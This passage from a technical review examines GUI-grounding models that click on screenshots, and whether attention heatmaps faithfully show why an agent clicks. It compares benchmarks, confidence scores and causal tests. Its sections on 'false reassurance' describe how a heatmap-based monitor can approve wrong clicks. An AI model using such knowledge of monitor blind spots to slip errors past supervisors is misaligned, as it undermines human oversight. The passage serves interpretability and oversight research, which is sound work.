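If this value is below ln 2, about 0.69, for at least one target pixel, that pixel has a higher probability than every competitor and the click is correct. In the example it is ln(1 + 0.10/0.09), or 0.75, so the loss reflects the failure. When Tian and colleagues changed only this part of the training and kept the selection of patches fixed, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose by 4.1 percentage points. The average probability inside the target's box hardly moved, from 77.4% to 76.8%, so the new loss improved the clicks by changing which pixel ranked first.

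The new loss applies only within a patch. *PixelOne* still trains the model to choose the patch using the total, and most of the errors occur in that choice. In one version of the larger model, the selected patch contained part of the target for 1,075 of the 1,581 items in ScreenSpot-Pro. The model chose a wrong patch for the other 506, while for 185 of the 1,075 it chose a suitable patch but a wrong pixel.

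### What the verifier adds

*GUI-Actor* handles misleading peaks with an optional verifier. The verifier receives the instruction and the screenshot with one candidate point marked, and predicts whether the mark is in the right place. In the example above, the verifier would check the bell first. If it rejected the bell and then accepted the settings button, the click would be correct even though the attention map had not changed.

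This can only work if the right element is often among the lower peaks. GUI-Actor tested this by counting an item as correct if any of the top three regions contained the target, and the score was substantially higher than with the top region alone. An attention map can hold several separate candidates at once, whereas models that write coordinates gained much less from three attempts because the attempts were nearly identical. In one example, the coordinates moved from (0.898, 0.667) to (0.899, 0.666), which is almost always the same element.

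Some of the lower peaks also mark valid alternatives. For the instruction "check shopping cart", GUI-Actor highlighted both an icon at the top right and the words "shopping cart" in the middle of the page. Both were clickable, but the benchmark accepted only the icon. A second peak can therefore mark another valid way to carry out the instruction rather than a mistake by the model.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the verifier raised the 7B model from 44.6% to 47.7%, a net gain of about 49 clicks, and the 3B model from 42.2% to 45.9%. *Seg2Click* reports that the effect varied by application. With the 7B model, the verifier added 10 percentage points in design and engineering software, but accuracy in scientific software fell from 50.8% to 47.2%, so there it must have replaced some correct first choices with wrong ones. Even with the verifier, more than half of the clicks missed. The scores don't distinguish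 misses where the target was not among the candidates from misses where the verifier failed to recognise it.

Anyone monitoring such a system needs the verifier's decisions as well as the heatmap. The heatmap shows where the candidates came from, but not why the verifier chose the third candidate over the first.

### A frozen model with a trained pointer

GUI-Actor-LiteTrain is a version of GUI-Actor used to test how much of its ability comes from the new action head and how much was already in the model. All of the original model's parameters are frozen, and only the action head and the special tokens are trained, roughly 100 million parameters for a 7B model. This version was far better at finding elements than the unmodified model. With the verifier, it came close to fully trained models that write coordinates.

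*GUI-Actor* concludes that the original model already perceives interfaces well, and that training a model to write coordinates may mostly teach it to convert places into numbers. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' results on tall, narrow screenshots, where attention still found the text but the written boxes failed. But a head with 100 million parameters can learn a good deal by itself, and its success shows only that the frozen vectors contain enough information to locate the element. The original model may not use that information in the same way when it writes coordinates, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether an untrained heatmap explains a written click.

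With full training, GUI-Actor performed well for its time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 7B version based on Qwen2-VL scored 40.7%, compared with 38.1% for UI-TARS-72B, a model about ten times its size that writes out coordinates. On ScreenSpot-v2, the version based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 92.1%.

Later tests weaken the case that attention is the better output. *Seg2Click* compared three kinds of output on the same small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B:

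| Output | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Written coordinates | 88.92% | 42.76% |
| GUI-Actor's attention over patches | 89.47% | 39.41% |
| Pixel mask | 89.94% | 44.28% |

On ordinary screens, the three methods perform almost equally well. On high-resolution professional screens, attention comes last, with about 53 fewer correct clicks than written coordinates. *Seg2Click* attributes this to each patch having only one score, even if it contains the target, a neighbouring control and some background. Enlarging the map by interpolation makes it look smoother but adds no information about what is inside each patch. *GUI-Actor* had argued that coordinates are too fine for the patches they are predicted from, but on these screens the finer output evidently helped more than it hurt.

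### GUI-AIMA trains the model's own attention

GUI-Actor's map comes from a separate head, so it doesn't show where the 36 layers of a model like Qwen2.5-VL-3B were attending. In GUI-AIMA, Zhou and colleagues use the model's ordinary attention heads instead. They add a token named ANCHOR after the screenshot and the instruction, read its attention to the screenshot patches in every head, and train the weighted average of those maps to match the target.

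One could instead train the attention from the instruction's own words, averaged over all words and heads. Zhou and colleagues tested this as a baseline, which they call vanilla attention grounding, and found that its accuracy fluctuated during training. Averaging gives words such as "the" as much weight as words that identify the target. The training also changes how the model processes words it already knows, which may damage other abilities. The ANCHOR token has no previous role, and because it comes last, it can draw on the whole instruction.

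The heads still need weights. GUI-AIMA compares each instruction token with all the patches, by the cosine similarity of their vectors, and sums the similarities over all layers. It selects the token *s* with the highest sum. For each head *h*, it then adds up the attention *A* from that token to the image and turns the totals into weights with a softmax over all heads:

$$m_h = \sum_i A^{h}_{s,i}, \qquad w_h = \frac{\exp(m_h)}{\sum_{h'} \exp(m_{h'})}, \qquad \hat a_i = \sum_h w_h\, A^{h}_{\text{ANCHOR},\,i}$$

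Zhou and colleagues call *s* a visual-sink query token. It is a word in the instruction and is unrelated to the visual attention sinks described earlier, which are patches. Zhou and colleagues don't use the ANCHOR token to choose the weights because its vector is random at the start of training.

GUI-AIMA's map is close to a plain average of the heads. A token's attention to the image is between 0 and 1 in every head, so the exponentials are between 1 and 2.72, and no head can count more than 2.72 times as much as another. A head that puts half of its attention on the image counts only about 1.5 times as much as one that puts a tenth there. Most of the improvement over an untrained average therefore has to come from changes in the heads themselves.

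GUI-AIMA also changes the labels, basing each patch's label on its overlap with the target's box and its distance from the centre of the box. The overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area of patch and box. The label falls with distance along a bell curve whose width is 0.8 times the size of the box. For example, a button one patch high and three patches wide that begins and ends in the middle of a patch touches four patches. GUI-Actor labels each of them 0.25, while GUI-AIMA gives the two inner patches 0.37 each and the two outer ones 0.13 each. A map that matches GUI-AIMA's labels peaks near the middle of the button, where a click is safest.

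To separate the effects of these choices, Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the same 45,000 examples:

| Version | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor | 87.42% | 35.99% |
| Vanilla attention grounding | 86.87% | 37.51% |
| ANCHOR token, all heads equal | 88.92% | 40.23% |
| ANCHOR token, weighted heads | 89.39% | 42.13% |
| The same with centre-weighted labels | 89.54% | 43.39% |

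The full method is 5.88 percentage points better than vanilla attention on ScreenSpot-Pro. The ANCHOR token accounts for 2.72 points of this, the head weights for 1.90 and the labels for 1.26. The ranking of these three components is uncertain, since a single score on 1,581 items has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. The score is also sensitive to the choice of the token *s*. Weighting the heads by all the words of the instruction gave 37.63%, hardly better than vanilla attention, and using the top three tokens instead of the top one gave 40.73%.

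The labels made a larger difference to GUI-Actor. In a comparison with about 254,000 examples, centre-weighted labels raised its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 37.63% to 42.76%. That fits the worked example, in which equal labels penalised a map with a sharp, correct peak. GUI-AIMA reached 49.78% with the same data and labels, so using the model's own attention improved the score further.

GUI-AIMA was trained on 509,000 examples from about 101,000 screenshots and scores 53.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 92.1% on ScreenSpot-v2. GUI-Actor's training set covers 9.6 million elements. In their own runs on ScreenSpot-Pro, Tian and colleagues measured 53.89% for GUI-AIMA and 46.4% for GUI-Actor-7B, close to the published figures.

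Zhou and colleagues also tested which heads the trained model depends on. Using only the 30% of heads with the highest weights, the model scored 53.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, almost the same as with all of them. Using only the 30% with the lowest weights, it still scored 38.1%. The weights do identify the more useful heads, but the less useful ones can find about 70% as many targets on their own. Before training, averaging attention over all heads of the same base model found only 3.6% of the targets in tests by Ma and colleagues, who read the attention from a word of the instruction. Training has apparently spread information about the target's location across much of the network, so a heatmap from a single head of GUI-AIMA would show only a small part of what determines the click.

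Reading the model's attention can take a lot of time and memory. Most software computes attention with FlashAttention, which saves memory by never storing the full table of weights. Storing the full table for GUI-AIMA took 4.5 seconds and 24.8 gigabytes of memory per click. Zhou and colleagues compute only the rows they need, for the ANCHOR token and the instruction, which reduces this to 0.8 seconds and 10.7 gigabytes. Writing coordinates instead took 1.1 seconds and 8.4 gigabytes.

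### A second look at an enlarged crop

Many of GUI-AIMA's misses on ScreenSpot-Pro are close. In one analysis, 306 wrong clicks would have been correct if the target's box had been up to five patches larger, including 158 that needed only one extra patch. In these cases, attention is high in the right part of the screen, but the map is too coarse to pick out the right icon.

GUI-AIMA can therefore run twice. The first map gives an approximate location. The program then crops a 616-pixel square around it, doubles its size and runs the same model on it. The second run needs no further training and raises the ScreenSpot-Pro score from 53.8% to 61.5%. Near misses in the analysis fell from 306 to 147.

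Enlarging the crop helps more than removing the rest of the screen. Cropping without enlarging corrected 156 wrong clicks but made 107 correct ones wrong. When the crop was also enlarged, it corrected 215 and made 33 wrong. Cropping alone still helped somewhat, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to there being fewer irrelevant patches.

Two passes produce two attention maps, and only the second, computed over a crop of the screenshot, determines the click. The first map covers the full screenshot and shows why the program chose that crop, but it may peak on an icon next to the one the model clicks. If the target lies outside the crop, the second pass can't find it.

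By late 2026 other systems had overtaken both models. The largest version of *PixelOne* scores 72.04% on ScreenSpot-Pro in a single pass. UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes its coordinates as text, has the same score in tests by Tian and colleagues. Accuracy is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer one kind of output, and the readable map is now the more distinctive advantage of coordinate-free models.

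### Why that region?

Such a map guarantees only that anyone with the final map and the rule can recompute the click, and that editing the weights changes the click accordingly.

The map doesn't show why a patch gets a high weight. In GUI-Actor, the weight is high when the patch's projected vector matches the ACTOR vector, but the match could depend on the text of a label or on an icon's shape, colour or usual position on the screen. It may also depend on content outside the patch, because the patches exchange information before the head scores them. For example, a heading beside a button can raise the button's weight while the heading's own weight stays low.

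Two failures of GUI-AIMA in Microsoft Word illustrate this. In one, a window named "Paragraph" was open, but the model chose a button outside it that had the same function and that the user could not click at that moment. In the other, the task required a click on "Picture" and then on "Select Picture", but the model went straight to the second. The map shows which button the model chose in each case, but it can't show whether the model failed to detect the open window or misinterpreted it, or whether it represented the order of the steps at all.

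## Measuring whether peak, click and target agree

In a coordinate-free model, the peak and the click nearly always fall on the same element, so the main check is whether that element is the target. In a coordinate-writing model, the peak may also miss the clicked element. Researchers have often compared attention with the target, because test data includes a box around the target, but few have compared attention with the click.

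### Counting hits

The simplest measure is the share of test items on which the attention peak lies inside the target's box. This is the attention-map counterpart of element accuracy. It measures how well the map locates the target, but not whether the peak matches the click.

Counting how often the peak lies inside the clicked element shows whether the map predicts the click. This requires a box around every element the model might click. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained such boxes by running a detection program on every screenshot, and used them to sort the wrong clicks of ten models on five datasets. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of the wrong clicks landed on another element, compared with about 23% to 39% expected for clicks at random positions outside the target. Most wrong clicks therefore have a clicked element to compare with the peak. For a click on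 empty background, the distance between peak and click is the only available measure.

Checking both the peak and the click against the target sorts the cases from the browser-tab example into four cells:

| | Click on the target | Click elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Peak on the target | Justified confidence | False reassurance |
| Peak elsewhere | False alarm | Justified alarm |

The heatmap is misleading when the peak is on the target but the click misses it (false reassurance), or when the peak is off the target but the click hits it (false alarm). When both miss the target (a justified alarm), a full count also has to separate cases where the peak lies on the clicked element from cases where it lies elsewhere.

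Separate accuracy figures for the peak and the click don't show how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. On ScreenSpot-v2, Ma and colleagues report 54.7% accuracy for the attention map of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 55.0% for the click coordinates it writes. The map and the click could be right on nearly the same items, or they could both be right on as few as 9.7% of items, with exactly one right on the other 90.3%.

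High overall agreement can be misleading too. Suppose that out of 100 items, the peak and click are both on the target in 60 and both elsewhere in 15. In another 20, only the peak is on the target (false reassurance), and in the remaining 5, only the click is (false alarms). The peak and click are right or wrong together on 75 items, but 20 of the 35 wrong clicks have a peak on the target. A supervisor who trusted the attention map would therefore have approved 57% of the mistakes.

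Duplicate elements, such as an author's name and picture that open the same profile, inflate the count of false reassurance. Yuan and colleagues found 193 items on a code-hosting site for which several elements matched the instruction and did the same thing. On these items, three models scored 28.5% to 35.2% when clicks had to land in the annotated box, and 90.7% to 100% when scored by what the click did. The problem seems smaller in the *ConClick* datasets. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to review 500 clicks on wrong elements from these datasets, and in 94% of cases it labelled the annotated target as the only element that fitted the instruction.

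### Mass, spread and position

Many studies use the whole map instead of just its peak. One common measure divides the attention mass in the target's box *B* by the target's share of the screen, where *N* is the number of patches on the screen and |*B*| the number in the box:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} a_i}{|B|/N}$$

Evenly distributed attention would give a value of 1. *HumaniBench* (2025) instead divides by the average over all boxes of the same size, as Zhang and colleagues did in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*. A baseline of this kind is necessary because the raw mass is often small. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) reports that the target object received a consistently low share of attention in every model it evaluated on the question-answering benchmark GQA.

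Entropy, which *Trifuse* computes over connected regions, can also be computed over single patches. It is then 0 if one patch has all the attention and ln *N* if every patch has the same amount. This version ignores where the patches are. Two bright patches give the same value whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the screen. Lin and colleagues therefore use two measures that include position. They compute the centroid μ, which is the average position of the attention, then the variance σ² around it, and the distance *d* from the centroid to the target:

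$$\mu = \sum_i a_i\, p_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_i a_i \lVert p_i - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad d = \frac{\lVert \mu - g \rVert}{D}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of patch *i*, *g* is the centre of the target and *D* is the diagonal of the screen. The weights over the image must add up to one for μ to be an average position.

Suppose a screen is 1,000 pixels wide and has a single row of 50 patches. The target fills one patch at *x* = 100, and a similar button fills one at *x* = 900. If each gets half the attention, the centroid is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 900 = 500, where there may be nothing. The table compares this attention map with three others. Spread is the standard deviation, σ, and distances are in pixels.

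| Attention | Peak | Ratio *R* | Entropy | Spread | Centroid | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% target, 50% other button | Tie | 25 | 0.69 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 40% target, 60% other button | Other button | 20 | 0.67 | 392 | 580 | 480 |
| 100% other button | Other button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 800 |
| 30% target, the rest even | Target | 15 | 3.34 | 304 | 386 | 286 |

Only the last map has its peak on the target, yet it has the highest entropy and a lower ratio than the first two. The second map has a ratio of 20 but peaks on the wrong button. The third is perfectly concentrated, but none of its attention is on the target. In the last map, the centroid is 286 pixels from the target only because the faint background pulls it towards the middle of the screen. If the target were at *x* = 500 and the two bright patches were both distractors, the first map's centroid would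 be at distance 0 from the target, even though the target received no attention.

Even a compact region can have a misleading centre if it covers several elements. In some failures of *Seg2Click*, the pixel mask extended over neighbouring layer controls, alignment buttons or colour swatches, and its centre fell outside the target's box.

### How attention narrows in Qwen3-VL-8B

Lin and colleagues measured variance and centroid distance in Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. At each step they read attention from the most recent token and averaged it over all layers. That token is the last token of the prompt at step 0 and the first token of the answer at step 1.

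At step 0 the variance is high, and the published heatmaps show attention on several plausible elements. At step 1 the variance drops sharply, and it stays low for the rest of the answer. The centroid moves closer to the target between step 0 and step 1, whether the click is right or wrong. From then until the end of the answer, it stays near the target when the click is right and much further away when the click is wrong. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model picks a region while processing the prompt and only refines the position as it writes.

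Part of this pattern may have other causes. The maps at steps 0 and 1 come from different tokens with different query vectors, so the change of token may explain some of the drop in variance. Averaging over layers can also make attention look scattered. If half the layers attend only to *x* = 100 and the other half only to *x* = 900, the average is the first map in the table above, even though no single layer divides its attention.

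More importantly, the distance from the attention centroid to the true target doesn't show whether attention was on the clicked element. Suppose the target is at (500, 500), the model clicks at (900, 500), and all the attention is on a third element at (500, 100). The centroid is 400 pixels from the target, the same distance as if attention had been on the clicked element. The persistent distance in failed cases suggests that attention was often away from the target, but not that attention predicted the click.

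In an appendix, Lin and colleagues show heatmaps with both the target and the predicted point. In these examples, attention contracts to a small region at step 1 and the click falls inside it, sometimes on a distractor. The examples are direct evidence that attention and click can coincide when both are wrong, but the appendix doesn't count how often this happens. A second appendix repeats the measurements with another model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, and on two more benchmarks, OSWorld-G and MMBench-GUI. The pattern is the same in all six combinations of model and benchmark, but the distances are again measured to the target.

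The appendix also describes the attention in failed cases as misaligned from step 0, while in the main text the attention in successful and failed cases diverges after step 1. If the main text is right, the attention map at step 0 would be a poor warning of a wrong click, even if the click was already determined by then.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that variance and centroid don't directly measure which element the model selects, since unrelated regions can also attract strong attention. They still argue that the right element usually remains among the candidates in failed cases, an assumption behind their method, Re-Prefill. One of their reasons is that the centroid's distance from the target stays bounded, but the screen's diagonal limits the distance between any two points on it, so the argument has to rest on the example heatmaps. A count of how often the peak lies inside the clicked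 element, separately for right and wrong clicks, would be much stronger evidence, and they could have made it from the maps and predicted points they already had.

### Attention near the target in a small phone model

In *Decoupling What from Where*, Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) measured attention mass near the target in a much smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B. They trained it on recorded phone use to predict where an action should take place. They gave the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, to some versions but not to a baseline.

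Attention counted as near the target if it was within a distance of 0.10, with the screen's width and height both scaled to 1. On average, 2.6% of the image patches are that close. On a phone screenshot of 540 by 1,140 pixels, this area extends 54 pixels to each side of the target and 114 pixels above and below, so it can include several controls.

| Token that supplies the attention | Baseline | Action type added to the text tokens | Action type as an extra token |
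|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Token that predicts the first digit of *x* | – | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Token that predicts the first digit of *y* | 11.7% | 11.1% | 9.5% |

At the last prompt token, the share of image attention near the target is only about one and a half times chance. It rises to roughly four times chance when the model is about to write *y*. Chauhan and Ilyasov conclude that most of the localization they can see happens after the model has the *x* coordinate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, attention narrowed right after the first output token. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and measures differ, and Chauhan and Ilyasov supplied the correct answer instead of letting the model write its own.

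When the correct answer is supplied, the token that predicts *y* has the correct *x* available. Suppose attention were spread evenly over a vertical band reaching 0.10 to either side of that *x*. The band has an area of 0.20, and a circle of radius 0.10 around the target has an area of 0.031, so about 16% of the attention would fall near the target. The measured 10% to 11% could therefore arise without any information about *y*. When the researchers used each model's own answer instead, they still found 8.5% to 9.2% near the target, so the result doesn't depend on having the correct *x*. However, the model's own *x* can narrow the search in the same way.

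Across models, more attention near the target did not mean better predictions. The baseline had as much attention near the target as the models that knew the action type, but it was less accurate. On 120 screens, it placed 31 predictions (0.258) within the same radius of the target, compared with 43 (0.358) for a model that knew the type.

Within a single model, attention and accuracy moved together to some extent. When Chauhan and Ilyasov gave the model in the middle column the wrong action type, its accuracy fell, and its share of attention near the target fell from 11.1% to 6.4% or 4.9%, depending on which wrong type they used. For the model with the extra token, the share fell only from 9.5% to about 8%. In a larger experiment, the same kind of error reduced that model's accuracy from 24.2% to 15.5% or 7.9%, so a small change in attention can accompany a large change in accuracy.

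Chauhan and Ilyasov note that these figures come from 120 screens, one training run (seed) and one layer, three quarters of the way through the model, with attention averaged over all heads. They also caution that attention is not the same as information flow. The single seed is a serious limitation, since the baseline's accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 28.0% over five seeds on a larger set of screens. From the one-seed attention run, the researchers first concluded that removing the action type from a trained model did not hurt its performance. With five seeds, they could no longer rule out a loss of about six percentage points.

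### Attention on the region the model chose

*ConFoThinking* (2026) makes the comparison missing from both studies, but for questions about images rather than clicks. For cases where the model wrote a wrong box and gave a wrong answer, the paper compares attention inside that box with attention inside the correct region. Attention is stronger in the correct region in middle layers, but drifts away from it in late layers.

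If the same holds for interfaces, one failed click can fall into two cells of the four-way table, depending on which layer the heatmap comes from. A middle-layer heatmap would give false reassurance, while a late-layer one could give a justified alarm. Averaging over all layers, as Lin and colleagues do, combines the two. *HumaniBench* also shows heatmaps in which the box is wrong even though attention is visible around the correct person.

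*ConClick* reports the closest measurement on screenshots. Zhang and colleagues took failed clicks by Qwen3-VL-8B, subtracted the attention score of one distractor from that of the target, and found that the target did not consistently score higher. This suggests that when a click on an interface misses, attention sometimes favours the target (false reassurance) and sometimes favours another element (justified alarm), but it does not show how often each occurs. The sample includes only failures that a retrained version of the model got right, so it may not represent wrong clicks in general.

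### Confidence in the output digits

A running agent has no labeled bounding box for the target, so a program that has to stop doubtful clicks can't use the attention mass inside the target or the distance to it. It can still use the entropy or variance of the attention, or the agreement between peak and click. It can also ignore attention and check the model's confidence in the coordinate digits it generated.

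Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed the Peak Sharpness Score for this in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*. When a model writes a position such as 0.71, the 7 largely determines where the click lands. Before choosing that digit, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each digit from 0 to 9. If 7 is right, 6 and 8 should also score fairly high, because they represent nearby positions. A high, smooth peak in these scores should therefore indicate confidence.

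Let *v*₀ to *v*₉ be the ten logits and *m* the highest of them. The method averages the steps between successive digits on each side of the peak, weights the two slopes by the number of steps, and multiplies the result by *m* and a constant of 4.5. Adding up successive steps cancels everything between the peak and the ends. If the peak is at a digit from 1 to 8, the published formula therefore reduces to

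$$\text{PSS} = \frac{4.5\,m}{9}\big(|m - v_0| + |m - v_9|\big) = \frac{m\,(2m - v_0 - v_9)}{2}$$

Suppose digit 7 has a logit of 0.8, and digits 0 and 9 have logits of 0. The score is 0.64 whether the logit of digit 2 is 0 or 0.79. The score therefore can't detect a near tie between digits 2 and 7, which corresponds to two strong candidates in different parts of the screen. It also doesn't measure whether the peak is smooth.

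Tao and colleagues still found differences on the benchmark ScreenSpot:

| Model | Correct click | Near miss | Other wrong click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 ± 0.28 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 0.32 ± 0.28 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 ± 0.33 | 0.54 ± 0.33 | 0.40 ± 0.31 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 ± 0.30 | 0.43 ± 0.30 | 0.25 ± 0.24 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations. According to Tao and colleagues, correct clicks don't differ significantly from near misses but do differ significantly from other wrong clicks. They take this to mean that in a near miss the model has found the right element and only misplaced the click. However, they count any wrong click close to the target as a near miss, even if it lands on a neighbouring button.

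The groups' scores overlap heavily. If the scores followed bell curves, a random correct click by ShowUI-2B would score higher than a random click from the last column about two times in three. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the proportion would be close to one in two.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, use the entropy of each digit instead, so that every rival digit counts. They also weight it by place value, because an error in the hundreds digit moves the click 100 times as far as an error in the units digit. For a three-digit coordinate, where *H* is the entropy of each digit, the uncertainty is

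$$U = \frac{100\,H_{\text{hundreds}} + 10\,H_{\text{tens}} + H_{\text{units}}}{111}$$

In one example, a correct click had an entropy of 2.29 in a units digit and 0.19 in a hundreds digit, while a wrong click had 0.27 in the units digit and 2.06 in the hundreds digit. A plain average over the digits made the correct click appear more uncertain, at 1.41 against 0.92. Weighting the digits made the wrong click appear more uncertain, as it should, at 1.90 against 0.35.

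Li and colleagues compared their score with twelve other signals on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct click gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its click is right | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
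| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Gap between the top two digits | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.824 |
| Average digit entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Digit entropy weighted by place | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The third row is a simplified version of the Peak Sharpness Score, and it does account for a close rival. The second row comes from *SafeGround* (2026), which has the model predict the click several times and treats widely scattered points as a sign of uncertainty. This takes ten times as much computation here but needs no access to the model's internals. *SafeGround* also sets its threshold for acting with a statistical guarantee that the rate of wrong clicks stays below a chosen limit.

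If EvoCUA-8B skips the half of its clicks with the lowest weighted confidence, it avoids 78.6% of its wrong clicks, and 81.0% of the clicks it still makes are correct. The weighting is designed for models that write each digit as a separate token, so it doesn't suit models with a single token for each position from 0 to 999. Li and colleagues recommend unweighted entropy for those models.

### Attention as a warning of wrong clicks

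None of the twelve other signals that Li and colleagues tested uses attention. Apparently no test published in 2026 has scored an attention measure as a predictor of wrong clicks on screenshots, so it is unclear whether one would beat digit entropy or add anything to it. A useful test would include confident mistakes, where digit entropy is low but the attention peak lies on a different element from the click.

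Some recent systems use attention to decide which parts of the screen to re-examine. ReClick, the second method in *ConClick*, covers the screen with four overlapping crops and scores each one by attention. It enlarges the two highest-scoring crops and a third crop around the original click, then predicts a click in each. It chooses among the original click and the three new ones by how probable their coordinates are in the other views and how close together they lie. Attention has no direct role in this final choice.

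ReClick raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' trained model on ScreenSpot-Pro from 66.03% to 72.36%. Without the two crops chosen by attention, accuracy was 66.29%, so almost all of the gain depends on them. But the ablations don't include two randomly chosen crops, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using attention to choose the crops and how much from looking at more of the screen at higher magnification.

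## Testing whether the attended region decides the click

To test whether attention caused a click, a developer has to change the attended region, or the part of the model that attends to it, and see whether the click moves. Counting how often the attention peak and the click agree can't show this. Models that write coordinates need such experiments. In a coordinate-free model, attention is already known to determine the click, because the program computes the click from the attention weights.

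### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about the same problem in text classifiers in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that decide, for example, whether a film review is positive. In most of these models, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from the whole review. A single attention layer then averages the vectors, and the model predicts from the average.

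Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the highest weights should also matter most by other measures. They measured each word's importance by deleting one word at a time and by computing gradients, then compared these rankings with the attention ranking. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, the correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for IMDB film reviews. With a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, it was about 0.65.

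Jain and Wallace also changed only the attention weights, not the word vectors. In one negative review, the model's original weights highlighted the word "waste". When they substituted weights that highlighted "was" instead, the prediction stayed the same. They found such alternatives for many texts and concluded that a heatmap can't show that a model made its prediction because it attended to certain words.

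This can happen because the model mixes information between the words before the attention layer. Suppose the vector of "waste" counts 3.0 towards a negative verdict, and the vector of "was", which has absorbed much of its neighbours' meaning, counts 2.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the total is 2.99, and with the weights swapped it is 2.91. The model converts these totals into probabilities of 0.048 and 0.052 that the review is positive, so opposite heatmaps give nearly the same output.

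Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. As a control, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight changed the class of only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset, and removing the random one changed it far less often. On one dataset, 8.7% of documents changed class only when the highest weight was removed, and 1.3% only when the random one was.

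They then removed attention weights one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. Removing the highest weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ordering them by gradient often took fewer still. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the other way around. In models without an encoder, where words couldn't exchange information, the attention order generally worked as well as the gradient order.

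Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights. A model learns the components that compute attention together with the rest of its parameters, so weights substituted separately for each text may be weights the model would never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second set of weights with the same output doesn't rule out the first as an explanation, because an output can have more than one explanation.

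They first tested whether the models needed attention at all. On a dataset of news articles, a model with equal weights on all words scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so results on that dataset could provide little evidence for either position. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. Finally, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. Their success supports Jain and Wallace, although the attention maps could not differ as much as the ones inserted by hand.

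The imitators' attention was less useful, however. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple model that processes every word separately, and measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes records | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
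| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter, but this isn't a general rule, since the imitator's weights worked just as well on a third dataset, of anaemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to a person, while a faithful one has to reflect how the model reached its output. A supervisor or developer who relies on a heatmap of a screenshot needs a faithful one.

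Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect, and that the effective part of the attention weights has a causal role in a transformer's predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute.

Some of the 2019 results should apply even more strongly to models that click on interfaces. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned models with a single attention mechanism. In a model with more than a thousand attention maps, information can reach the output by many other routes if one map changes. Patches also exchange information in the vision encoder, so the vector of a patch that receives high attention may contain information about its neighbours.

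Other results, from yes-or-no text classifiers, may not carry over to clicks. Such a classifier reduces a whole text to one number, which many different sets of attention weights can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that randomly rearranging the weights without changing the output was much harder when the model had to pick one name out of a news article. Picking one button out of a screenshot is closer to that task, so fewer attention maps may lead to the same click.

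The method of removing the highest weight and comparing the result with a random removal applies here with one adjustment. Serrano and Smith warn that when a model has very many possible outputs, almost any intervention changes the output. A click that moves by one pixel is a different output but usually has the same effect. If all the elements have boxes around them, one can count a change only when the click moves to a different element.

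### Removing image tokens and attention heads

The most thorough experiments on models that write positions use photographs. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked three models to write the bounding box of a named object. Models sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, so the researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the object edited out. They kept only the objects that all three models recognised in the original but not in the copy, which left 2,248.

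They then replaced the visual tokens that covered the object with an average token computed from other images. The table gives the localization score, which is the share of boxes that overlap sufficiently with the true box, averaged over three definitions of "sufficiently":

| Tokens replaced | InternVL-3.5-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
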